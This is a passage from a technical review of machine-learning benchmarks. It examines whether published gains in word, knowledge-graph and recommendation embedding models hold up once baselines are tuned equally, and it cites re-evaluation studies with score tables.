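Six of the eight tests measured similarity or relatedness, and the other two were analogy tests. The MSR analogies are all grammatical, while about half of the Google analogies concern facts such as capital cities. The table gives scores multiplied by 100, at a window of 2. "Plain" means that word2vec's extra devices are switched off, and "tuned" means that the settings were chosen by cross-validation. The similarity columns are averages over the six tests, and the analogy columns use the better of two formulas for picking the answer.

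| Method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, tuned | Google, plain | Google, tuned | MSR, plain | MSR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 55.3 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 43.9 | 53.5 |
| SVD | 61.2 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 59.1 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| SGNS | 58.5 | 63.0 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 59.2 | 64.4 |
| GloVe | 53.2 | 57.3 | 46.5 | 66.6 | 57.6 | 59.1 |

Using the best settings for each test raised scores by more than 6 points on average over the plain settings, and by up to 15.7 points for PPMI on a test of relatedness. Only about one point of the average gain comes from choosing the settings on the test data. On similarity tests, PPMI, SVD and SGNS scored within 2.2 points of one another after tuning, with SVD slightly ahead. SGNS slightly outscored SVD only at a window of 10.

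The same experiments can approximate the 2014 comparison. According to Levy and colleagues, Baroni and colleagues ran word2vec with its recommended settings, which its designers had already tuned, but ran PPMI and SVD without the shift by log k or the exponent of 0.75. They also ran SVD with its textbook exponent p = 1, which badly hurts its performance. On Levy's data, SGNS, a prediction method, averages 60.8 on similarity with word2vec's recommended settings, while the counting methods average 55.3 for plain PPMI and 55.1 for plain SVD with p = 1. Giving PPMI the same recommended settings raises it to 60.9, and setting p to 0 alone raises plain SVD to 61.2. Changing only the settings therefore removes a lead of more than five points, although this isn't an exact reconstruction because the corpus and tests weren't identical to those of 2014.

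On the MSR analogies, however, SGNS kept most of its lead over PPMI, which was 15.3 points before tuning and 10.9 after, and its lead over SVD hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conjecture that SGNS makes better use of contexts like "the", perhaps because of how it weights examples, or because PPMI sets all negative associations to zero while SGNS keeps them. They didn't test either explanation. The result contradicted an earlier paper by Levy and Goldberg, which had found PPMI about as good as SGNS on both analogy sets. That paper had given PPMI, the older method, an advantage, because PPMI's contexts recorded where each neighbouring word stood ("the, one place to the left") and those of SGNS did not.

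A second claim from 2014, that GloVe beats SGNS, fared worse. With each method at its best window, SGNS was ahead on every test. The GloVe paper had added context vectors to word vectors only for GloVe, and had left out the MSR analogies. This verdict is less secure than the one on counting, because GloVe had the smallest grid and its formula for weighting word pairs stayed at the default. Two of the GloVe scores also conflict. The cross-validated Google score is 66.6, but the best score for any setting is printed as 59.6, so one of them must be wrong.

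Levy and colleagues also tested whether more text helps more than more tuning. They trained SGNS and GloVe on 10.5 billion words, seven times as many as in the small corpus, and searched fewer settings. They left out PPMI and SVD, which needed too much memory at that size. On three of the six similarity tests, searching more settings on the small corpus beat using the larger corpus. More text clearly improved the analogy results, with SGNS rising from 64.5 to 72.9 on MSR. SGNS was also the fastest method to train, which is an advantage over the older methods even where the scores are equal.

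### One scoring function on FB15k, 2015 to 2017

Knowledge graphs offer a case in which the model stays fixed and only its training changes. DistMult scores a triple of subject s, relation r and object o by

score(s, r, o) = s₁r₁o₁ + s₂r₂o₂ + … + sₙrₙoₙ

Yang and colleagues introduced DistMult in 2015. Toutanova and Chen, then Trouillon and colleagues, then Kadlec and colleagues trained the same formula on FB15k with different losses and settings.

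| Who trained DistMult | Loss function | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2015 | Margin ranking | 57.7 | 35.0 |
| Toutanova and Chen, 2015 | Cross entropy | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| Trouillon and colleagues, 2017 | Logistic | 82.4 | 65.4 |
| Kadlec and colleagues, 2017 | Cross entropy | 89.3 | 79.8 |

A margin ranking loss falls to zero once a true triple outscores a false one by a set amount, so the pair then contributes nothing to training. Cross entropy keeps raising the right answer's score relative to all the candidates at once. Kadlec and colleagues combined cross entropy with the Adam optimiser, 2,000 negatives per true triple and batches of 2,048, and dropped the constraint that vectors have a fixed length.

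By their count, the better-trained DistMult beat 27 of the 29 models previously evaluated on FB15k and its companion WN18, a graph of English words. (The 29 appear to include the three earlier versions of DistMult.) On FB15k, only one model had a higher Hits@10, at 92.7. DistMult beat even models that also used text or paths through the graph. Most of the models it beat had been published as improvements in architecture, whereas this result came from better training of one of the simplest formulas in the field.

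Kadlec and colleagues tuned only the old model, DistMult, so their experiment can't show that it is better than its rivals, but it does show that the published gaps were too unreliable to prove it worse. About 81 per cent of the test triples in FB15k and 94 per cent of those in WN18 are also reversed copies of training triples. This makes them easier to predict, so researchers replaced the two graphs with FB15K-237 and WN18RR.

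WN18 exposes a weakness in DistMult that no hyperparameter setting can fix. Swapping s and o in the formula leaves the score unchanged, so DistMult scores every relation as if it ran both ways. Suppose a graph contains the facts that a poodle is a kind of dog and that a dog is a kind of animal. Training gives (poodle, kind of, dog) a high score, so (dog, kind of, poodle) gets the same high score. When the question is what a dog is a kind of, "poodle" can then rank above "animal". Filtering doesn't remove "poodle" from the ranking, because the reversed triple is false.

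The scores on WN18 fit this account. Kadlec's DistMult ranked the right answer in the top ten about as often as ComplEx, whose complex numbers let the two directions score differently (Hits@10 of 94.6 and 94.7). But DistMult ranked the right answer first much less often, so its MRR was 79.7, against 94.1 for ComplEx. Some of this gap may come from tuning, because Kadlec and colleagues searched fewer configurations on WN18 and stopped training according to Hits@10. Earlier versions of DistMult had reached an MRR of 82 to 83, still far below ComplEx.

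### Five models in one search

Ruffinelli and colleagues ran the same hyperparameter search for five models on the two harder graphs. The search covered three loss functions, three ways of making negatives, two optimisers, several penalties and vectors of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each run lasted up to 400 epochs. The table compares the resulting test MRR with the first published score for each model on each graph.

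| Model | FB15K-237, first published | FB15K-237, common search | WN18RR, first published | WN18RR, common search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL (2011) | 27.0 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| TransE (2013) | 29.4 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| DistMult (2015) | 24.1 | 34.3 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| ComplEx (2016) | 24.7 | 34.8 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| ConvE (2018) | 32.5 | 33.9 | 43.0 | 44.2 |

The first published scores for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE all come from the 2018 paper by Dettmers and colleagues that proposed ConvE. In that paper, ConvE scored 7.8 points higher than ComplEx on FB15K-237. When the models were tuned in a common search, ComplEx gained 10.1 points and ConvE gained 1.4, which left ConvE 0.9 points behind. Ruffinelli and colleagues warn that anyone who later copied ComplEx's original score of 24.7 into a table of baselines was comparing a new model with a badly trained version of an old one.

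The ranking on FB15K-237 changed substantially after tuning. RESCAL, the oldest model, rose from third place to first, and ConvE fell from first to fourth. TransE fell from second to last, though it had the smallest hyperparameter search. The ranking on WN18RR changed less. ComplEx stayed first, and the spread among the four models other than TransE grew from 2.0 to 3.3 points, so equal tuning doesn't always narrow the differences between models.

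Ruffinelli and colleagues also compared their results with published scores for newer models. TuckER, a 2019 model that combines the three vectors through a shared block of learned weights, scored 35.8 on FB15K-237, against 35.7 for RESCAL. RotatE, also from 2019, treats a relation as a rotation of the subject's vector and scored 47.6 on WN18RR, against 47.5 for ComplEx. This time the comparison favored the old models, because they had been tuned in a large search while the new ones had only their original scores.

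Ruffinelli and colleagues did not include very large models in their search. Earlier researchers had trained DistMult and ComplEx with vectors of up to 4,000 numbers, and their ComplEx reached 37.0 on FB15K-237 and 49.0 on WN18RR, better than every other score in the comparison. Size doesn't fully explain these results, because in preliminary trials Ruffinelli and colleagues found a ComplEx configuration with only 100 numbers per vector that also scored 49.0 on WN18RR, though their main search missed it. The re-tuned scores are therefore lower limits on how well these five models can perform. The search also left out models such as ConvKB, which process each candidate triple separately and take too long to train.

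### When the newer models are tuned as well

Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, removed much of the remaining imbalance by rebuilding 21 models in one program, PyKEEN, and tuning all of them. This paper is the first version of the 21-model comparison cited earlier for its results on loss functions. They ran a separate random search for each of more than 1,000 combinations of model, loss, method of generating negative examples and treatment of inverse relations. Each search stopped after 24 hours or 100 trials, and the whole study used 24,804 hours of GPU time. The table compares their Hits@10 on WN18RR with earlier figures.

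| Model | Earlier published score | Ruffinelli and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 44.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| TransE | 50.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 |
| DistMult | 49.0 | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| ComplEx | 51.0 | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| ConvE | 52.0 | 50.4 | 56.3 |
| TuckER | 52.6 | – | 56.1 |
| RotatE | 57.1 | – | 60.1 |

Some of the progress credited to new architectures survives equal tuning. Tuning improved the newer models too, with TuckER gaining 3.5 points and RotatE 3.0, and RotatE kept a lead of 6.4 points over ComplEx. With vectors of 64 numbers, RotatE scored 58.3, more than its inventors had got with 500. On FB15K-237, TuckER came first and RotatE second. On YAGO3-10, a larger graph of facts about people, another recent model, MuRE, came first, and RotatE was again near the top.

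TransE, a very old model, also beat most of the published state of the art at the time, reaching 57.0 on WN18RR, although it had done very poorly in Ruffinelli's study. The difference probably lies in the search space. Ruffinelli and colleagues trained TransE only against sampled negatives, whereas Ali and colleagues also tried training it against every entity in the graph, which worked better on WN18RR. On YAGO3-10, Ali and colleagues used only sampled negatives to save computing time, and TransE did poorly.

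The two studies disagree about ComplEx and ConvE as well as TransE. On WN18RR, ComplEx beats ConvE by 4.3 points of Hits@10 in the study by Ruffinelli and colleagues, but loses by 2.6 points in the one by Ali and colleagues. Both teams tuned carefully and neither was promoting its own model, but they searched different hyperparameter ranges, and Ruffinelli and colleagues selected their best configurations by MRR. A difference of three or four points between two models in a single study, even a fair one, is thus weak evidence that one architecture is better. A 24-hour time limit also gives slow models fewer trials than fast ones.

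Before their main experiment, Ali and colleagues tried to reproduce published results with the published settings and often couldn't. TransE needed 4,000 epochs on WN18 instead of the reported 1,000. ConvE's code added a reversed copy of every triple to the training data, which the paper didn't mention and which seems essential to its scores. For SimplE, a relative of ComplEx, the result depended on how the program ranked ties. When a model gives many entities the same score, optimistic ranking puts the right answer first among them, while realistic ranking puts it in the middle. SimplE's scores on FB15k and WN18 were close to zero under realistic ranking and much higher under optimistic ranking.

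### Training against every entity

Jain, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Base Completion: Baseline Strikes Back (Again)*, changed mainly one thing. They trained ComplEx and SimplE with every entity in the graph as a negative, instead of a small random sample. These are the MRR scores:

| Model | FB15k | WN18 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplE, sampled negatives | 73 | 95 | – |
| SimplE, all negatives | 85 | 95 | 56 |
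| ComplEx, sampled negatives | 81 | 94 | 51 |
| ComplEx, all negatives | 86 | 95 | 58 |
| ComplEx-N3 | 86 | 95 | 58 |

ComplEx-N3 is a strong 2018 version of ComplEx with a different penalty and separate relation vectors for each direction. Plain ComplEx matched it on these three graphs once it was trained with all the negatives. On FB15k, SimplE's deficit to ComplEx shrank from 8 points to 1. The benefit of extra negatives on that graph levelled off at about 2,000 per true triple, the same number Kadlec and colleagues had chosen for DistMult.

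Scoring every entity takes far more memory in some architectures than in others. ComplEx merges the subject and relation into one vector and compares it with all the entities in a single matrix multiplication, but RotatE computes a separate difference vector for each candidate. With a batch of 500, vectors of 100 numbers and the 14,541 entities of FB15K-237, RotatE must hold about 727 million numbers at once, while ComplEx needs about 1.5 million. Jain and colleagues could train RotatE this way only by using short vectors and splitting up each batch. RotatE's MRR rose by 3 points on three of five graphs and by a point or less on the other two.

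### Is a better loss function progress?

A researcher who had worked on these models could object that much of this isn't tuning. Cross entropy and training against all entities were new ideas in this field, and they brought real gains. DistMult became a far better predictor between 2015 and 2017.

The objection is right about the gains, but it doesn't justify the comparisons. The papers presented the improvements as evidence for a scoring function, which can be checked by training an older scoring function the same way. DistMult, RESCAL, ComplEx and SimplE all improved greatly when researchers did this. The paper that introduced ConvE also proposed training each subject and relation against all entities at once. In later studies, that training method helped many other models, while the convolutional network that gave ConvE its name had no consistent advantage.

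The loss function also explains only part of the improvement. In Ruffinelli's search, ComplEx scored 3.8 points lower on FB15K-237 without cross entropy, while its total gain over the first published score of 24.7 was 10.1 points. The first difference comes from validation data and the second from test data, so the estimate is rough, but together they suggest that a well-tuned ComplEx with an older loss would have scored around 31. More than half of the gain came from the other settings, some of which, like the separate relation vectors, were also recent.

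The effects of architecture and training can't always be separated. TuckER and ConvE did badly with a margin ranking loss on FB15K-237, and DistMult did well there only with cross entropy and all negatives. If an architecture makes a good training method computationally practical, as ComplEx does, some of the result should be attributed to the architecture. Ali and colleagues conclude that what researchers call a model is a combination of scoring function, loss, negatives and treatment of reversed relations, and that a score should be attributed to the whole combination.

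### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The old models still serve as baselines. *HyperComplEx* (2025) proposes a model that mixes several geometries and compares it with six others, including TransE, RotatE, DistMult and ComplEx. The scores of these old models therefore still affect what counts as an advance.

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of model. In *KGATE*, Loire, Brière and colleagues (2026) trained TransE on FB15K-237 in seven libraries with nominally identical settings, including the vector size, loss, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

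| Library | MRR |
|---|---|
| TorchKGE | 24.2 |
| PyTorch Geometric | 23.8 |
| KGATE | 23.4 |
| AmpliGraph | 15.5 |
| DGL-KE | 8.7 |
| PyKEEN | 7.9 |
| LibKGE | 5.9 |

Loire and colleagues attribute the differences to choices fixed in the libraries' code. For DistMult, for example, TorchKGE rescales the entity vectors at the start of every epoch, PyKEEN rescales them by a different rule and also penalises the relation vectors, and three other libraries do neither. The original DistMult paper described the rescaling but came without code, so each team had to interpret the description.

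KGATE is the team's own library, and the table is weak evidence about which library is best. LibKGE came last, yet Ruffinelli and colleagues used it to reach 31.3 with the same model on the same graph. No library came near that figure with these untuned settings. The experiment shows how much hidden hyperparameters can change a score when the declared ones stay the same, so any baseline score from a different library is suspect.

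Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested four of the old models on much larger extracts from Freebase, the source of FB15k. In one experiment, on a random tenth of such a graph, TransE had an MRR of 0.73, ahead of ComplEx at 0.69 and DistMult at 0.68. TransE had come last in Ruffinelli's common search on FB15K-237. The size of the graph may explain the change in ranking, but the researchers used settings recommended in an earlier paper and didn't tune the models again, so TransE's lead could partly reflect how well those settings suited it.

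Even a fair comparison of MRR doesn't measure whether a model makes the same predictions each time it is trained. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, retrained seven models with different random seeds and checked how many top predictions two runs shared. Runs with nearly the same MRR often proposed quite different facts, because MRR depends only on the rank of the one known answer. Configurations with a higher MRR weren't reliably more stable. Someone looking for candidate uses for a drug may therefore get a different list from each run, even with the highest-scoring model.

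Equal tuning also gets harder as graphs grow. Kochsiek, Niesel and Gemulla (2022) point out in *Start Small, Think Big* that a single trial on a very large graph can take too much computation for the searches described here. Their method, GraSH, tries many configurations briefly on small parts of the graph and keeps only the promising ones for larger parts and longer training. The whole search takes about as much computation as three full training runs, and it produced state-of-the-art results on large graphs.

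## Do gains in recommendation models survive equal tuning?

Meta-Prod2vec is a variant of SGNS for recommendation that also trains on facts about the items, such as each song's artist. Its inventors reported that it predicted the next item in a listening session better than plain SGNS. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested both models on data from Deezer and on 30Music, a public collection of internet radio sessions. They tested SGNS alone on sales from an online shop and clicks on a news site. The table gives HR@10 in per cent.

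| Model and settings | 30Music | Deezer | Shop | News clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS, Gensim defaults | 11.16 | 8.13 | 22.21 | 3.07 |
| SGNS, all tuned except α | 22.24 | 14.43 | 26.17 | 24.14 |
| SGNS, fully tuned | 23.75 | 15.73 | 26.34 | 26.26 |
| Meta-Prod2vec, published settings | 19.41 | 14.24 | – | – |
| Meta-Prod2vec, tuned | 20.85 | 15.62 | – | – |

On 30Music, Meta-Prod2vec at its published settings beats SGNS at its defaults by 8.25 points, but when both are tuned, SGNS leads by 2.90 points. On Deezer, tuning both turns Meta-Prod2vec's 6.11-point lead into a tie. Tuning added 12.59 points to SGNS on 30Music but only 1.44 to Meta-Prod2vec, probably because some of Meta-Prod2vec's published settings had already been tuned, while SGNS's defaults came from work on language.

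Tuning SGNS changed four settings together. On 30Music, the best configuration trained for 110 epochs instead of 5, used a window of 3 instead of 5, lowered the subsampling threshold from 0.001 to 0.00001, and moved the sampling exponent α from 0.75 to −0.5. The unusual negative exponent doesn't explain the whole reversal, because SGNS with α left at 0.75 and the rest tuned reached 22.24 per cent, more than the tuned Meta-Prod2vec. Keeping α at 0.75 and re-tuning the other settings lowered the score by 1.51 points on 30Music, 2.12 on the news clicks and 0.17 on the shop data. The published scores don't show how much each of the other three settings contributed to the remaining gain. Training length is a plausible main cause, since five passes over 100,000 sessions give a model far fewer updates than five passes over a billion words.

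Tuned Meta-Prod2vec keeps an advantage over SGNS on pairs of songs that never occurred together in training, where its extra information should help most. It scores 8.84 per cent against 8.29 on 30Music, and 5.43 against 4.52 on Deezer. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the two models level on these pairs, but both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, given the confidence intervals of ±0.1.

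### Matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M

An older task in recommendation is to predict how many stars a user will give a film. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. Errors of 1, 0.5 and 0 stars give an RMSE of 0.65. Matrix factorisation, the standard baseline, gives each user and each film a vector and predicts the rating from the dot product of the two vectors.

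Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, looked at five years of papers that used MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million ratings, and reran the baselines because the reported scores were suspicious. Two entries, RSVD and Biased MF, are essentially the same method, yet one had an RMSE of 0.8256 and the other 0.803. Bayesian matrix factorisation, which averages over many sampled sets of vectors instead of using one, was among the worst methods on MovieLens 10M, although it had been the best way to fit matrix factorisation models in the Netflix Prize, a public rating-prediction contest that ended in 2009.

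| Method | Published score | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation by gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| The same, with time and viewing history | – | 0.7523 |
| MRMA (2017), the best of the new methods | 0.7634 | – |

Plain Bayesian matrix factorisation, with 512 numbers per vector, matched MRMA, the best of the new methods. Adding time and viewing history, two refinements from 2008 and 2009, put it well ahead, and one further addition lowered its RMSE to 0.7485, which is 0.0149 better than MRMA. Together, the new methods had lowered the best published RMSE by 0.0181 from 2013 to 2017.

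Many of the original papers reported standard deviations and significant differences. One gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, but setting the method up properly changed its score by 0.056 from the published value, about 140 times as much. Rendle and colleagues doubt that an ordinary hyperparameter search would have found the problem. Someone unfamiliar with a method may search the wrong ranges, and may not know that it needs centred data, shuffled examples or a particular initialisation.

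The Netflix Prize shows how long it can take to get even a simple method right. Early in the contest, a plain matrix factorisation scored 0.9094 on the public test set. Other teams later brought the same basic model down to 0.8985. This improvement of 0.0109 is larger than the 0.0096 that the leading team's whole system gained between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Contestants had a reason to keep improving an old model because only the score counted, whereas someone who gets a better score from an old model on MovieLens usually can't publish the result.

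Rendle and colleagues tuned only the old methods in the MovieLens experiment, so it has the same limits as Kadlec's DistMult experiment. They accept that MRMA and its rivals might also improve with more careful tuning.

### Neural models against nearest neighbours

By 2019, most new recommendation models were neural networks. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers that proposed such models for ranking items, all from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available with a usable split. If anything was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers met these criteria.

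They then reran each paper's experiment on its own data and with its own metrics, adding simple baselines. None of these learns an embedding. ItemKNN represents an item by the list of users who chose it, and measures the similarity of items i and j as

sᵢⱼ = rᵢ·rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

The shrink term h lowers the similarity of items with little data. Suppose two obscure songs have the same two listeners and no others. At h = 0 their similarity is 1, while two hits that have 200 listeners each and share 150 of them have a similarity of 0.75. At h = 10 the obscure pair falls to 0.17 and the hits only to 0.71. Another baseline, RP³β, follows random walks from a user to items, on to other users and back to items. It then divides by each item's popularity raised to the power β, which limits the advantage of popular items much as a sampling exponent can.

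Each baseline got 35 trials of Bayesian optimisation, while the seven neural models kept the best settings reported for the same data in their original papers. Six of the neural models did not consistently beat the simple methods. The seventh beat them, but did not consistently beat a tuned linear model.

One of the six, Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), shows what the comparison looked like in detail. Its inventors had included ItemKNN, but without the shrink term, and hadn't reported how they tuned the baselines. These are the HR@5 scores:

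| Method | CiteULike-a (papers) | Pinterest (images) | Epinions (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |
| ItemKNN | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
| RP³β | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
| CMN | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |

On the first two datasets CMN loses by a point or two. On Epinions it beats every personalised baseline, but recommending the most popular items to everybody beats CMN by 12 points. Popularity is much more concentrated on Epinions than on CiteULike-a, and the items CMN recommended there were 8 to 25 per cent more popular than those the baselines recommended. Its lead over them may therefore come from favouring popular items rather than from predicting individual taste better.

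A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers, 12 of them reproducible. It raised the tuning budget to 50 trials per baseline and added non-neural learned models such as iALS. Long-known simple methods outperformed 8 of the 12 neural models. With the learned baselines included, only one neural model was clearly ahead, and only on one dataset.

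These experiments are fairer to the new methods than the MovieLens rerun was, because inventors usually choose good settings for their own methods. They do not cover the 14 papers whose experiments outside researchers could not run.

### The dot product and the older matrix methods

Neural collaborative filtering (NCF), a well-known recommendation model from 2017, replaces the dot product of a user's and an item's vector with a neural network that learns how to combine them. A network can in principle approximate any such formula, which made it natural to expect results at least as good, but it has to learn the formula from examples. Given (1, 2) and (3, 4), for instance, it has to learn to multiply 1 by 3 and 2 by 4 and then add the results, which the dot product does by definition.

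In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues tested the claim on the original paper's datasets. They concluded that a properly tuned dot product does better than the learned similarity, and that learning a dot product with a network is hard in practice. A year later, Anelli and colleagues repeated the re-test on the same data with three more algorithms and 15 more metrics, according to Said and Bellogín's *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026).

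The 2021 study of iALS found that this older matrix method was competitive with much newer models once tuned. The method's best results needed vectors with thousands of dimensions, far more than the usual 64 or 128.

BPR, a 2009 loss function that trains a model to score a chosen item above one the user didn't choose, has a similar history. Milogradskii and colleagues found in 2024 that matrix factorisation with BPR can match current models if it is implemented and tuned well. Tuning is only part of the explanation here, because several third-party versions of BPR had left out features of the original.

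### BERT4Rec and SASRec

SASRec (2018) and BERT4Rec (2019) are transformers that embed the items in a user's history and predict what comes next. SASRec processes the history in order, while BERT4Rec hides random items and predicts them from the items on both sides. The BERT4Rec paper reported better scores than SASRec, but later papers disagreed about which was ahead. The dispute concerns training length and loss, whose effects are confounded with those of architecture.

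Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, found that the original code didn't reach the published scores with its default configuration, but did when trained for much longer, up to 30 times as long. Papers that used BERT4Rec as a baseline with those defaults therefore likely understated its performance.

The models also differ in their losses. SASRec's original loss compares each true next item with one random negative, while BERT4Rec's uses cross entropy over all items. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, a single uniformly drawn negative will be a particular wrong item in only about one of every 10,000 examples, while cross entropy includes that item every time. Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023) found in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* that SASRec beat BERT4Rec in both accuracy and training speed when trained with BERT4Rec's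 loss. Sampled negatives also worked for SASRec, provided there were many more than one.

This matches what happened with knowledge graph models, where training against every entity improved one scoring function after another. Training a model to fill in hidden items may still help on some data, but the original comparison couldn't show this because the model trained this way also used the stronger loss.

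### Diffusion models, 2023 to 2026

The same pattern has continued with newer architectures. A diffusion model, a type best known for generating images, learns to remove random noise added to data step by step. DiffRec (2023) applies this to the row of ones and zeros that records a user's choices. The cleaned-up row gives a score for every item, including those the user hasn't seen.

Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, re-examined DiffRec and three later papers, all from SIGIR, a leading conference on search and recommendation. They ran the authors' code ten times per experiment and tuned 18 baselines with up to 50 Bayesian trials each. For every one of the four papers, at least one baseline equalled or beat the diffusion model. These are NDCG@10 scores for DiffRec, its variants and some of the baselines on a dataset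 of Amazon book ratings:

| Method | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 0.0743 |
| SLIM (linear model) | 0.0707 |
| RP³β | 0.0699 |
| T-DiffRec (uses the time of each choice) | 0.0566 |
| MultVAE (neural network, 2018) | 0.0527 |
| DiffRec | 0.0450 |
| iALS | 0.0387 |
| Matrix factorisation with BPR | 0.0275 |

DiffRec's score is almost exactly the published 0.0451, so the original result wasn't exaggerated. But the original comparison included only six neural models and BPR matrix factorisation, and left out the methods that do best on this dataset. DiffRec beats iALS and BPR here even after 50 tuning trials each, though iALS beats it on Yelp's business reviews. The choice of baselines can matter as much as the effort spent on tuning them.

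Some of the published results for diffusion models could not be reproduced, even apart from any comparison with other models. On MovieLens 1M, DiffRec's published NDCG@10 was 0.0901, but the ten new runs averaged 0.0856. Scores for GiffCF, another of the models, varied by up to 18 per cent between runs, and none of the four papers had reported any variation. The 2026 journal version of *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* classifies only 25 per cent of the reported results as fully reproducible.

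Benigni and colleagues did not retune the diffusion models. They argue that whoever proposes a method has to prove its superiority, and that inventors facing stronger baselines would have tuned their own models harder. That is a reasonable rule of evidence, but it leaves open how well a diffusion model could perform after a new hyperparameter search. Partly in response, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since put 14 diffusion models into one program in *Eval4DiRec*. They want to standardise the number of diffusion steps and the noise schedule as part of the test. If that meant using the same settings for all models, it would repeat the mistake of giving every model the same vector size.

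Results for other model families are mixed. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined models that try to infer what a user wants, and each performed worse than at least one traditional model. For graph neural networks, which pass information between linked users and items, the results depend on the dataset. Anelli and colleagues (2023) found that traditional models did surprisingly well on some datasets, but some graph models were better on others.

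The re-tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Said and Bellogín surveyed the reproducibility papers at RecSys, the field's main conference, from 2020 to 2025, and listed 17 studies that each re-examine a single earlier paper. Thirteen of these added at least one algorithm, but only eight added a dataset, and MovieLens and Amazon data dominate the whole collection. Some reproducibility papers also rely on a library's default settings or don't describe their tuning, the same fault that many of these papers were written to identify in earlier work.

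### Flaws that tuning can't repair

Tuning the baselines doesn't make a comparison reliable if the test is flawed. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) examined ten papers on graph-based models and found faulty data splits, information leaking from test data into training, and code that differed from the published description. Leakage can raise any model's score, usually most for the model that is best at memorising, so the ranking may be wrong even if every model was well tuned.

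The metric can also reverse the ranking of two models. To save time, many papers rank the right item against 100 random ones instead of the whole catalogue. Suppose that, in a catalogue of 10,000 items, model A always ranks the right item 200th, while model B ranks it first half of the time and 5,000th the other half. On the full catalogue, HR@10 is 0 for A and 50 per cent for B. Among 100 random items, on average only two of the 199 that A ranks above the right one appear, so A scores almost 100 per cent and B still scores 50 per cent.

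Software is a third source of error, as it is for knowledge graph models. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) cites evidence that common recommendation libraries give different results even when they simply recommend the most popular items. That method has almost nothing to tune, so the differences must come from how the libraries prepare the data or compute the scores.

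### Tuning and data errors in one benchmark

*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, November 2026) allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of flaw. It examines HuggingBench (2025), a benchmark for recommending AI models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The benchmark has 38,624 users, 25,080 items and about 1.07 million likes. Podstawski reran all eleven of its recommendation methods and closely reproduced most of the reported scores. These are measured in Recall@10, here the share of a user's held-out likes that appear among the first ten suggestions.

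The search grids listed several learning rates, but the tuning program never applied them, so the tuning was less thorough than it looked. Every run used the default rate, and configurations that differed only in learning rate repeated the same run. Podstawski tested other rates, with the rate actually applied, for two of the strongest methods. The default remained the best for LightGCL. For KGCL, with its data corrected, a lower rate and longer training raised Recall@10 only from 0.1604 to 0.1619. The bug did little harm in these two cases, but its effect on the other nine methods is unknown.

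A limit of 100 epochs hurt results more. Training reached the limit before it was due to stop in seven or eight of 29 settings, depending on the random seed. Of the 23 affected runs, 21 improved with a limit of 500 epochs. The score of LightGCN, a popular graph model, rose from 0.1297 to 0.1362.

Even so, simple linear models scored highest. EASE predicts a user's choices from their other choices, using weights computed in a single matrix calculation. Podstawski tried three values of its one hyperparameter and got 0.1684, against 0.1578 for the best result in the original benchmark. RP³β reached 0.1699, and a refined version of EASE reached 0.1746. ItemKNN, which did well on the Amazon books, scored 0.1406, below several of the neural models. Simple methods as a group do well in these studies, but none is reliably the strongest.

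The benchmark's most serious fault was a numbering error unrelated to tuning. Some of the methods also use a knowledge graph about the items, and they look up each item in the graph by its number in the list of likes. In three of the four graphs, the numbers didn't match. One item, the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, was paired with facts about an unrelated application. Correcting the numbers improved every method that used these graphs, by 4 to 73 per cent, and reversed 10 of 27 comparisons between graph-based configurations in all three seeds. Extending the training reversed one of 36 comparisons.

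The data error and the short training also interacted. For KGRec on one of the graphs, correcting the data appeared to raise Recall@10 by 0.061 with 100 epochs, but by only 0.037 with 500. The model learned more slowly from the scrambled facts, so stopping at 100 epochs left it less fully trained. About two fifths of the apparent loss from the data error at 100 epochs was therefore due to short training.

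## Do gains in image and text embeddings survive equal tuning?

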